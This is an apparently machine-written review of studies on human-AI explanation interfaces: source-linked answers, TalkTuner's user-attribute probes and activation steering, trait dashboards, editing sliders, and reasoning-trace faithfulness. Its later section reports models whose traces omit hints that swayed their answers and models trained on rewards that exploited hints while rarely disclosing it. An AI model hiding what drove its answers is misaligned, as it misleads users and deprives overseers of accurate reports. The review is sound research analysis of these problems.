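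People with explanations trusted the system more and relied on it more, including when it was wrong. The chat and the dashboard did not differ significantly in their effects on understanding, trust or reliance. People made decisions both before and after seeing the advice, so making a first judgement evidently did not prevent this overreliance. The result counts against overload as the main problem but fits Fok and Weld's argument, since neither a dashboard nor a chat lets people verify that a borrower will repay. However, the chat followed fixed rules, and a language model might answer questions more usefully.

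More fluent explanations also have risks. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language models wrote explanations of varying persuasiveness for a system's predictions. The explanations did not improve people's average accuracy. They increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as reliance on right ones, and they made decisions slower.

Language models can also show sources, which people can check. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The paper presents a system that answers questions about scientific papers. It goes further than ordinary citations by splitting both the answer and the papers into separate claims, matching each claim in the answer to evidence,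 and marking claims that have no support. It also shows relevant claims that the answer left out.

Twenty-six researchers each did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a version that had ordinary citations. In each task, they asked a language model questions about papers and then edited text it had written. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not change its text significantly more, and their confidence in the finished text was about the same. Some found the interface cluttered, and they were working under time pressure. In the terms of the maze study, PaperTrail reduced the effort of finding an unsupported claim but not of repairing it, because repair still meant reading the papers, the work the model was supposed to save.

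The study may also have missed useful changes because it measured reliance by edit distance. This is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original text into the edited version, adjusted for length. Correcting "increased" to "decreased" in a 1,000-character passage changes two characters, or 0.2% of the text, but reverses a finding. Rewording two sentences for style might change 20% and leave every mistake in place. To find out whether lower trust led to better corrections, researchers would have to plant known errors in the text and count how many of them people corrected.

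## Can users read and adjust a language model's internal representations?

People can use sources to check what a language model writes, but sources don't show what the model has inferred about them. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday can look up the hotels it suggests, but can't see whether the model inferred that they were a student or a surgeon, or whether it would have planned a different trip for someone else. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out, because language models often give convincing but false explanations of how they reached an answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to read these inferences from a model's activations and let users change them.

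A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activations. LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 5,120 of them per token at each layer. No single number stands for the user's age, but a combination of them might. A linear probe looks for such a combination:

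p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and −1, and a probe for "female" has weights 0.6 and 0.8. The total is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so the probe gives a probability of 73% that the user is female.

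The weights also provide a direction in which to push the model. Activation steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength N, to the activations while the model is working:

x′ = x + N × v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and N is 2, the activations become 4.2 and 0.6. The total rises to 3.0 and the probe's reading to 95%. The reading has to rise, because the activations move in the direction that the probe measures. Finding out whether the model's answers also change requires an experiment.

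Researchers can also find a direction without training a probe. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, and how Rimsky and colleagues got a more stable direction by averaging such differences over many examples.

### How TalkTuner reads its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot built using probes and steering. A dashboard beside the conversation shows the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that LLaMa2Chat-13B appears to attribute to the user.

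To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations labeled with the user's attributes. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user was, for example, an older adult or a man. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not reliably judge education unless the user had mentioned it.

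The researchers then added to each conversation an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at that sentence's last token. Each probe learned to separate one category, such as "adolescent", from the others. On conversations they had not been trained on, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

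Chen and colleagues treat this accuracy as evidence that the model has an internal "user model". But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on short sequences from the conversations' text, without activations, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. All of TalkTuner's published reading scores fall within the classifier's margin of error. The imaginary users had been written to reveal their attributes, so the activations could add very little to what the text already showed. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy does not show whether the model represents its user. The steering experiments are better evidence, because they test whether the directions affect what the model writes.

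### Why the best probes for reading were not the best for steering

For steering, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes, which they call control probes. They left out the unfinished sentence and used the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers.

They compared the two sets on 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite categories such as "female" and "male". GPT-4 then judged which answer went with which category, so random guessing would be right half the time.

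| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were two or three points better at identifying the user, but the control probes were better at changing the answers. Steering worked on 117 of the 120 questions with the control probes and on 105 with the reading probes, although the difference for socioeconomic status was only one question.

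A probe can read an attribute from any pattern that accompanies it, including one the model doesn't use. Suppose one activation reflects how old the user sounds and another determines what sort of answer the model writes. In the training conversations the two rise and fall together, but the first is less noisy, so a reading probe gives it most of the weight. Steering with that probe then mostly changes the first activation and barely affects the answer.

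Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes did better because they learned from activations that the model was about to use for many different tasks, whereas the reading probes learned from activations for a single task, naming the attribute. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares directions from different points in the text across three models and finds that the strongest come from points where the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text that merely contains it.

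This is a problem when a display is also a control. In TalkTuner, a bar shows the model's confidence in each attribute, and users can click an arrow to "pin" it at 100% or 0%. Chen and colleagues describe pinning "male" at 100% as making the model fully confident that the user is a man, but their method doesn't ensure this. It adds a vector in a different direction from the one the bar measures, at a chosen strength that isn't tuned to bring the reading to 100%. The full bar therefore shows what the user asked for, and the model may have changed by less or more than that.

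A designer could show the user's setting and a fresh reading side by side, or use the control probes for both reading and adjusting the model. The second option would lower accuracy by two or three points, but the bar would then measure what the arrow changes. That loss may matter less than a display that seems not to respond when the answers change, or that responds when they don't.

### What 19 people learned from the dashboard

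Chen and colleagues recruited 11 women and 8 men, all of whom had used chatbots before. The participants asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with a dashboard they could only read, and one with a dashboard that also let them pin attributes and regenerate the answer.

The dashboard starts with every attribute marked "unknown" and becomes more accurate as people reveal more. After six turns of conversation, its readings for age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask about socioeconomic status, so they could not check those readings. Eight participants were surprised that the model had such a picture of them or that it was so accurate.

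The 78% accuracy is less impressive because the participants were so alike. All 19 had at least a college degree, and only two were over 35. If those two were under 65, a dashboard that labeled every participant an adult, college-educated woman would have been right 86% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that the probes can tell real users apart. The probes were also clearly less accurate on real conversations than on the synthetic ones.

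Averaged over all turns, including early ones when the model had little information, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With so few participants, one or two unusual conversations could account for much of this gap. But some of the women found the errors frustrating, and one said she was a little offended at not being understood.

### Wrong about the person, right about the model

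One man asked the chatbot what to wear to a party without mentioning his gender, and it kept suggesting dresses. The dashboard accurately showed that the model had classified him as a woman, which explained the bad advice. Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times.

The 78% figure therefore compares the readings with users' real attributes, which doesn't measure whether the dashboard is faithful to the model. Suppose the bar had correctly read "male" while the chatbot went on suggesting dresses. The reading would have counted as accurate, but the man would not have known why he was getting this advice. Someone trying to correct the chatbot may learn most from readings that are wrong about them, as long as the model makes the same mistake. Someone worried about privacy has more reason to care whether the readings are right about them.

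To test whether the dashboard's readings are right about the model, researchers could record them before each answer and have judges guess, from the answer alone, what kind of user it was written for. If the readings are right, the judges' guesses should match them, even when both are wrong about the user. Chen and colleagues reported individual cases, such as the one about the dresses, but did not count how often the readings matched the answers.

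### Using the controls to look for bias

Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour by changing an attribute and comparing the answers. The man who had received the dresses asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and then set his socioeconomic status to low. The new plan lasted eight days, although he hadn't changed his request. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights. After they steered it towards low status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

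Three participants got longer and more detailed answers after telling the system they were male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers with the setting on male, said it made her sad that the better settings didn't match her own profile. Users can run the same test less formally by writing "I'm a man" in the prompt, but five participants said without being asked that they preferred the dashboard. One did not want to keep typing out all her details.

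These comparisons show how the model responds when someone changes its activations, possibly by more than an ordinary conversation would. A person with little money who asked for ten days in the Maldives might still get a ten-day plan. The researchers could have checked by having the model answer the same request in conversations where the text made the user's income obvious. If low-income users got shorter plans there too, that would show that the dashboard had revealed something that happens to real users.

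Ten participants linked their trust to whether the model's representation of them was correct. Being able to correct that representation also increased trust, while finding stereotypes often reduced it. Losing trust in a chatbot that gives women vaguer answers is reasonable. It is less clear that people should trust a travel plan more because the chatbot guessed their age correctly, since that is little evidence that the hotels are good.

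Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's inferences, and seven worried about their privacy, some because companies might use the information for advertising. Correcting a mistake can also be uncomfortable, since a person with little money might not enjoy setting their own status to "low", as one participant pointed out. Even so, participants strongly wanted to see the readings (an average of 6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00), and several preferred knowing about the model's assumptions to having them hidden. One participant noted that the model would have made those assumptions even without the dashboard, and she would not have known about them.

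Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so the public might react differently. Chen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and trained the probes entirely on synthetic conversations. They also assumed that the four attributes are independent, so a user who lowers the status setting might change the model's estimate of their education without knowing it. They had to drop a non-binary category because the synthetic conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. A non-binary user can set both "male" and "female" to 0%, but the dashboard has no category for them.

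### Showing people what kind of chatbot they have made

TalkTuner displays the model's representation of its user, but a dashboard could also display the model's own tendencies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that such a display could help people trust a chatbot to the right degree, for example by warning them when features related to safety become active.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a version of this idea with people designing a chatbot. Participants wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its role and personality, and then saw a forecast of how it would behave. The forecast covered eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, sycophantic and honest, or hallucinatory and truthful.

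For each pair, the researchers first built a trait vector. For empathy, they wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for deep understanding and the other for detachment. With each prompt, the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 40 questions, such as how it would support a friend who had just lost their job, for a total of 400 replies. Another language model rated how much empathy each reply expressed, and the researchers discarded those that didn't fit their prompt. They averaged the activations over each remaining reply, then averaged the results separately for the empathetic and detached replies. Subtracting the detached average from the empathetic one gave a direction from detachment to empathy.

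To score a new system prompt, the program takes the activations at its last token, a, and projects them onto the trait vector, b:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The score measures how far the activations point in the direction of the trait. If a is (2, 1) and b is (3, 4), then a · b is 10, ‖b‖ is 5 and s is 2. The program divides by the length of b again to make different traits more comparable, giving 0.4. It then divides by the highest score that the researchers obtained from prompts designed to express the trait as strongly as possible. If that was 0.5, the chart shows the chatbot as 80% empathetic and 0% unempathetic.

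The chart is a ring with a wedge for each trait, and the higher the score, the further the wedge extends from the centre. Desirable traits are on a green section, harmful ones on red and neutral ones on grey. Users can see the overall shape at a glance and point to a wedge for details.

In the experiment, 80 people each designed a chatbot that offers emotional support. After writing a system prompt, they predicted how strongly the chatbot would express each trait. Forty-two then saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

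### Did people misjudge their chatbots?

Karny and colleagues could analyse 15 traits, and participants' average predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of them. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. The researchers conclude that people are too optimistic about the chatbots they design.

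They may be, but the comparison depends on the two scales meaning the same thing. A participant who gives a chatbot nine out of ten for empathy may mean "very empathetic", while 90% on the chart means nearly as empathetic as the most extreme prompt the researchers could generate. Participants also rated each pair of opposing traits on a single scale from 0 to 10, which left only five steps on either side of the middle. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. Still, predictions and scores rose and fell together for all 15 traits, so participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait.

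The chart made no detectable difference to what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group (p = .783), and their final chatbots had similar scores. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour and no more satisfied with the result. But they rated the chart very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to use it again (6.05).

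The task may have left little to improve. Almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable support chatbot, and with only ten minutes to chat, neither group revised much. The interface also cleared the conversation whenever someone changed the prompt. One participant noticed a low score for honesty on the chart, although she had asked for honesty, and then saw the chatbot present false information. The chart did not show her which words in the prompt to change.

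### Was the extra trust earned?

After the conversation, people who had seen the chart reported more trust in their chatbot than the other group, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = .042). Karny and colleagues attribute this difference to the chart, but the evidence for that is weak. The chart group already reported somewhat more trust before the conversation, though not significantly (p = .193), and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The difference after the conversation was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers.

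Whether any extra trust in the chatbots was justified depends on how well the chart predicted their behaviour. To check the chart's scores, the researchers had another language model write 25 system prompts for each trait, at five levels of intensity, and tested how closely the scores followed the requested levels. The share of the variation in scores that the requested level accounted for (R²) ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but was only about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination. The forecast was therefore weak for two of the three traits the researchers had included for safety reasons.

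Even a perfect R² would show only that the scores track the instructions in a prompt. A chatbot instructed to be honest can still make things up, and the researchers did not compare the scores with how participants' chatbots behaved. The scores also depended on details that should not matter. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and missing punctuation made the scores unreliable.

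If people based their trust on what the chart showed, those whose chatbot scored high for flattery should trust it less, as TalkTuner's users did when they discovered stereotypes. Higher average trust across the whole group, whatever their charts showed, is more consistent with people finding the display itself reassuring.

### Following a chatbot as it changes

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a display that updates after every message, so it can show how a chatbot changes during a conversation, which a forecast from the system prompt can't. It adds a graph of how a trait has moved over the conversation and marks the message that caused the largest shift. The display covers six pairs of traits in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

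The 246 participants first chatted without a display. In a second session, some again had no display, some had a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and some had the live version. Before and after each conversation, they rated the chatbot's traits. People with either display made smaller errors than those without one (d = −0.36) and were less overconfident about how well they could predict the chatbot. The live display did better than the fixed one (d = −0.32).

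These gains are modest, and the study's definition of error makes them hard to interpret. It measures error as the gap between a participant's ratings and the behaviour scores shown on the displays. Suppose a chatbot flatters its user throughout, but its sycophancy score is only 0.1. A participant who notices the flattery and rates it 0.7 has an error of 0.6 on that trait, while one who remembers the displayed score and copies it has none. The result shows that people can read the display and use it in their judgements, but this makes them better judges of the chatbot only if the scores are accurate.

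The researchers did more to check the scores this time. The scores closely tracked the intensity requested in synthetic prompts for all six traits (R² of at least 0.90), and three people who rated a sample of those prompts were off by about one point out of ten on average. In simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make the model much more sycophantic or the score missed the increase. Having people rate the replies without seeing the scores would help settle which is true and provide a fairer standard for judging participants.

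### Sliders for style and taste

Unlike TalkTuner, neither of these displays lets people change the model's activations. More recent tools offer sliders for changing them, mostly in tasks where the user can judge the result.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a program that lets users edit text with sliders. For each request, a small language model writes 30 versions, and the program finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most across them. Another model compares versions from the two ends of each direction and names the direction, for example "Formality" or "Urgency". Users see up to three sliders, and moving one adds its direction to the activations in proportion to their overall size. A comparison view marks what changed in the text.

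Sixteen people revised short pieces with the sliders and by typing instructions to the same model. In the slider condition, the researchers told them to rely on the sliders.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, median out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Own success, median out of 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with it | 7 people | 9 people |
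| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders saved time and effort, but people were divided on whether they gave more control. Those who preferred typing valued being able to ask for exactly what they wanted, and several people wanted both sliders and typing. When participants rated whether a slider changed only what its label described, the median was 4.5 out of 7, not significantly above neutral. Thirteen of them used the comparison view to check this.

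All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. This is an advantage over a blank text box, but it may not require access to activations. In a follow-up, eight other people compared the names of DimSteer's sliders with names suggested by an ordinary chatbot. They rated 81% of DimSteer's and 84% of the chatbot's as useful. DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (29% against 17%). Sliders based on the chatbot's suggestions could work by rewriting the prompt, but nobody tested any.

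*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) examined personal tastes, such as a preference for cheap or luxurious gifts. Fourteen people tried an ordinary chatbot and three steered ones. The first steered chatbot let users set the strength of the steering with a slider. The second set it from choices users made between pairs of answers before the conversation. The third adjusted itself according to how satisfied the user's messages sounded. To check whether the answers matched the preferences people had stated in advance, the researchers measured how similar the answers were to reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive businesses.

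Answers matched people's preferences moderately well with the slider (r = .46) and with the choice of pairs (r = .59), but hardly at all with the ordinary chatbot (r = .11). In the version based on pairs, however, the answers were nearly uncorrelated with the steering strength the system had set (r = .04), so the steering probably didn't cause the match. One participant who wanted luxury gifts got a strong setting for cheap ones and had to keep asking for something better. Typed corrections like these may have produced much of the match.

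The better matches did not make people significantly more satisfied, more likely to use the steered chatbots again, or more confident that they were in control. Some people liked setting the slider themselves, while others preferred to have the chatbot learn from the conversation. Even then, several wanted to see and correct what it had learned.

People can misunderstand what a slider does even when it is labeled. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports interviews with eight experts who steered an image model on a scale from −1 to 1. Setting a concept to −1 removed it and setting it to 1 doubled its activation, but only one expert understood this. Others thought they were retraining the model or adjusting its weights. If experts understand one slider so differently, the public will need to see the effects of each change, as DimSteer's users did.

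Steering too strongly can also degrade the model's output. Bo and colleagues limited their sliders to a range in which the text remained fluent. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) steers personality with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate patterns. Steering most traits had little effect on the quality of the output, but steering neuroticism left the model almost unable to write anything meaningful. A user would notice this, but a small loss of factual accuracy would be harder to spot, and none of the user studies measured it.

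Replacing the slider with words is another way to make the control easier to understand. *VERS* (2026) steers a model by editing a written explanation of its activations, then using a second component to turn the edited text back into activations. EluciDebug's users also corrected the explanation itself, but its bars were the classifier's own weights. A written explanation of activations is a translation, and errors could enter both when activations are turned into text and when the text is turned back into activations.

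### Do any deployed assistants offer this?

All of these interfaces are research prototypes, and none of the studies reports a widely used assistant with a similar display. Karny and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that current chat interfaces show users only the model's outputs. One reason is that building such a display requires access to read and change the model's activations. The prototypes therefore run on open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, and Bo and colleagues had to leave out closed models. Only the companies that run closed models could add such a display to them, and they would have to train and check the probes again for each new model.

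Users of a commercial assistant can still try a rougher version of TalkTuner's test. They can ask for the same travel plan in two new conversations, mention a high income in one and a low income in the other, and compare the results. They would need to repeat this a few times because a chatbot can answer identical requests differently. The test would show whether stating an income changes the advice, but not what income the assistant assumes when a user never mentions one.

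## Does a language model's written reasoning help users judge and redirect it?

Probes and sliders require access to a model's activations, which few users have. Written reasoning is ordinary text, and many chatbots display some of it with their answers. Users can read it to check whether an answer is right or to find out what caused it, but it may help with only one of these. If a chatbot's reasoning shows that a 15% deposit on a $240 hotel bill is $36, anyone can check the calculation, even if the model got the figure some other way. But if the reasoning gives a good argument for a particular hotel, the model may still have chosen that hotel for a different reason.

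### Traces, summaries and later explanations

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so it works from both the question and the trace when it answers. It can therefore respond to something in the question without mentioning it in the trace.

Users of commercial chatbots usually don't see the full reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries, while DeepSeek-R1, an open model, gives access to the raw text.

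Suppose someone asks a chatbot to choose a hotel in Lisbon. The raw trace might be several hundred words long and include a remark that the user seems short of money, so a cheaper hotel would fit. A summary might reduce this to "Comparing hotels by price and location", leaving out the inference about the user. If the user then asks why the chatbot chose that hotel, it might say that the hotel has excellent reviews. This explanation can't have influenced the choice, because the chatbot wrote it afterwards.

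### Does the trace mention what changed the answer?

To test whether traces are faithful, researchers plant a hint and see whether it turns up in the trace. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added clue, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model chose B the first time and C the second, they assume that the hint influenced the answer and read the trace to see whether it acknowledges this. Then

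faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and 12 of those 30 traces acknowledge it, the rate is 40%.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested two models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), traces in that study acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace can still omit something. When training with rewards led a model to exploit hints more, its traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

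Young tested 12 open models with similar hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

How researchers judge the traces matters a great deal. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether each trace depended on the hint for its answer. A second method accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

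| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

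A trace may contain a mention of the professor's preference for C, followed by an attempt to solve the problem independently that reaches C through a faulty argument. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude can reject it because the argument doesn't rest on the professor's opinion. This probably explains much of the 43-point gap for the expert hint. Such a trace gives the wrong reason for the answer, but a reader can still see that the opinion might have mattered.

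The lowest figure in the table may also be too low. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance. Moving the target option to the top of the list, without a verbal hint, produced 186 switches to it, while the hint about an earlier conversation produced 650. If 186 of the 650 were accidental, that hint's faithfulness rate, by Claude's judgement, could be as high as 50%.

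Whether a model's trace includes an influence on its answer also depends on how that influence reaches the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tests 15 models with cues that favour one option. When acting on the preference, all 15 disclosed this in their traces less often if the cue was implicit than if it was explicit. They also disclosed it less often if the cue came from a tool's output than if it came from the user's message. This is a problem for someone whose chatbot searches the web for hotels, because they may never see the page that influenced its choice.

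Traces still reveal much more than answers do. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint that had changed the answer, but only 28.6% of answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the trace mentioned the hint and the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The number of cases is so close to Young's that the two papers may share some data.

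These rates are for raw traces, and a summary can only lower them. If traces mention an influence 80% of the time and summaries keep three-quarters of those mentions, users will see it mentioned 60% of the time. If a trace or summary mentions a factor, that is some evidence that the factor mattered, but an omission is weak evidence that it didn't.

### Which format makes mistakes easiest to find?

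An unfaithful trace can still help people check an answer if they can follow the argument and spot where it goes wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out the argument. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then inserted one error into some of the solutions, such as a wrong sum or an assumption that contradicted the question.

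The researchers recruited participants through class announcements at their university and analysed data from 50. Each participant looked for errors in six solutions to the same problem, one in each format, without knowing which were flawed.

| Format | Favourite of | Located the error | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller questions, solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
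| Several attempts, with a majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors, while plain text was the best. People also rated plain text easiest to understand and said they would rely on it most. Perhaps a plan makes a solution look orderly, or gives readers two texts to compare.

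These percentages come from small numbers of people. The location rates are consistent with 21 of 22 people for plain text and 12 of 21 for the plan. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although it is one of many possible comparisons between formats. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 of 26 people and 5 of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The plan beat plain text as people's favourite by 13 votes to 11.

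Lim and colleagues conclude that more structure does not always help people evaluate reasoning. People located errors almost as well when GPT-5 divided the problem into smaller questions as when it wrote plain text, so the results don't show that structure is harmful in general. The smaller-questions format produced the most false alarms, even though more participants chose it than any other as the best for locating errors.

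People would probably catch fewer errors outside the experiment, whatever the format. Participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and by the sixth solution they had seen the same problem worked through five times. GPT-5 wrote the solutions for a reader when prompted, and its hidden reasoning could be longer and harder to follow. The 95.5% is therefore weak evidence of how well people could check a raw trace.

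### Do traces make wrong answers more convincing?

Participants in that study could work through short problems themselves. Palod and colleagues tested people who could follow the subject but probably couldn't solve the problems. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight questions with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

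The study had five groups of 25 participants. The first saw only the question and answer, the second also saw the raw trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw explanations with arguments only for the answer, and the fifth saw explanations with arguments for and against it. A third model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote both kinds of explanation after the answer.

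| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Later explanation, for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Later explanation, for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. Their figures support this only for the one-sided explanation, and only weakly. People who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones as people who saw no explanation. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. For example, it was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3%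 without an explanation.

People accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers only when the explanation argued both for and against the answer. The difference was seven points, which could be chance because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The trace's gain of almost 15 points on right answers is somewhat less likely to be chance. Arguing both sides resembles Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations, which did not significantly improve accuracy.

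After each question, the study's participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote on its way to the answers, and for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote after the answers already existed. The one-sided explanations seemed to give participants more insight into the model's reasoning, but they were mostly well-written arguments for its conclusion.

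People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Some of them may have taken a confusing trace as a sign that the model was having trouble.

### Missing steps and a confident tone

Some mistakes in a model's reasoning are harder to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowdworkers a picture and a short text describing a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Half of the verdicts matched the dataset's label. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. They also varied the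 tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% of people said yes if it had a contradiction and 66.3% if it had an invented detail, but only 39.4% if it had a missing step. With intact reasoning, 15.5% said yes. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. But readers can see a contradiction in the text, whereas they need their own knowledge to notice a missing step. Nor can they tell from the text alone that an unfaithful trace has left out an influence, such as a professor's opinion.

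People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people shown reasoning without errors (3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99). Noticing errors may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrusted the system may also have looked harder for errors. Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (r = .82), so people may examine reasoning least when they agree with its conclusion.

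Tone affected how many people reported errors but not how much they trusted the system. With hedged wording, 50.4% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. These averages seem to include the intact reasoning, because the average for the three damaged kinds alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop from hedged to confident wording may therefore be fewer people reporting errors in intact reasoning. Still, tone had the largest effect on reports of missing steps, which people needed the most encouragement to look for.

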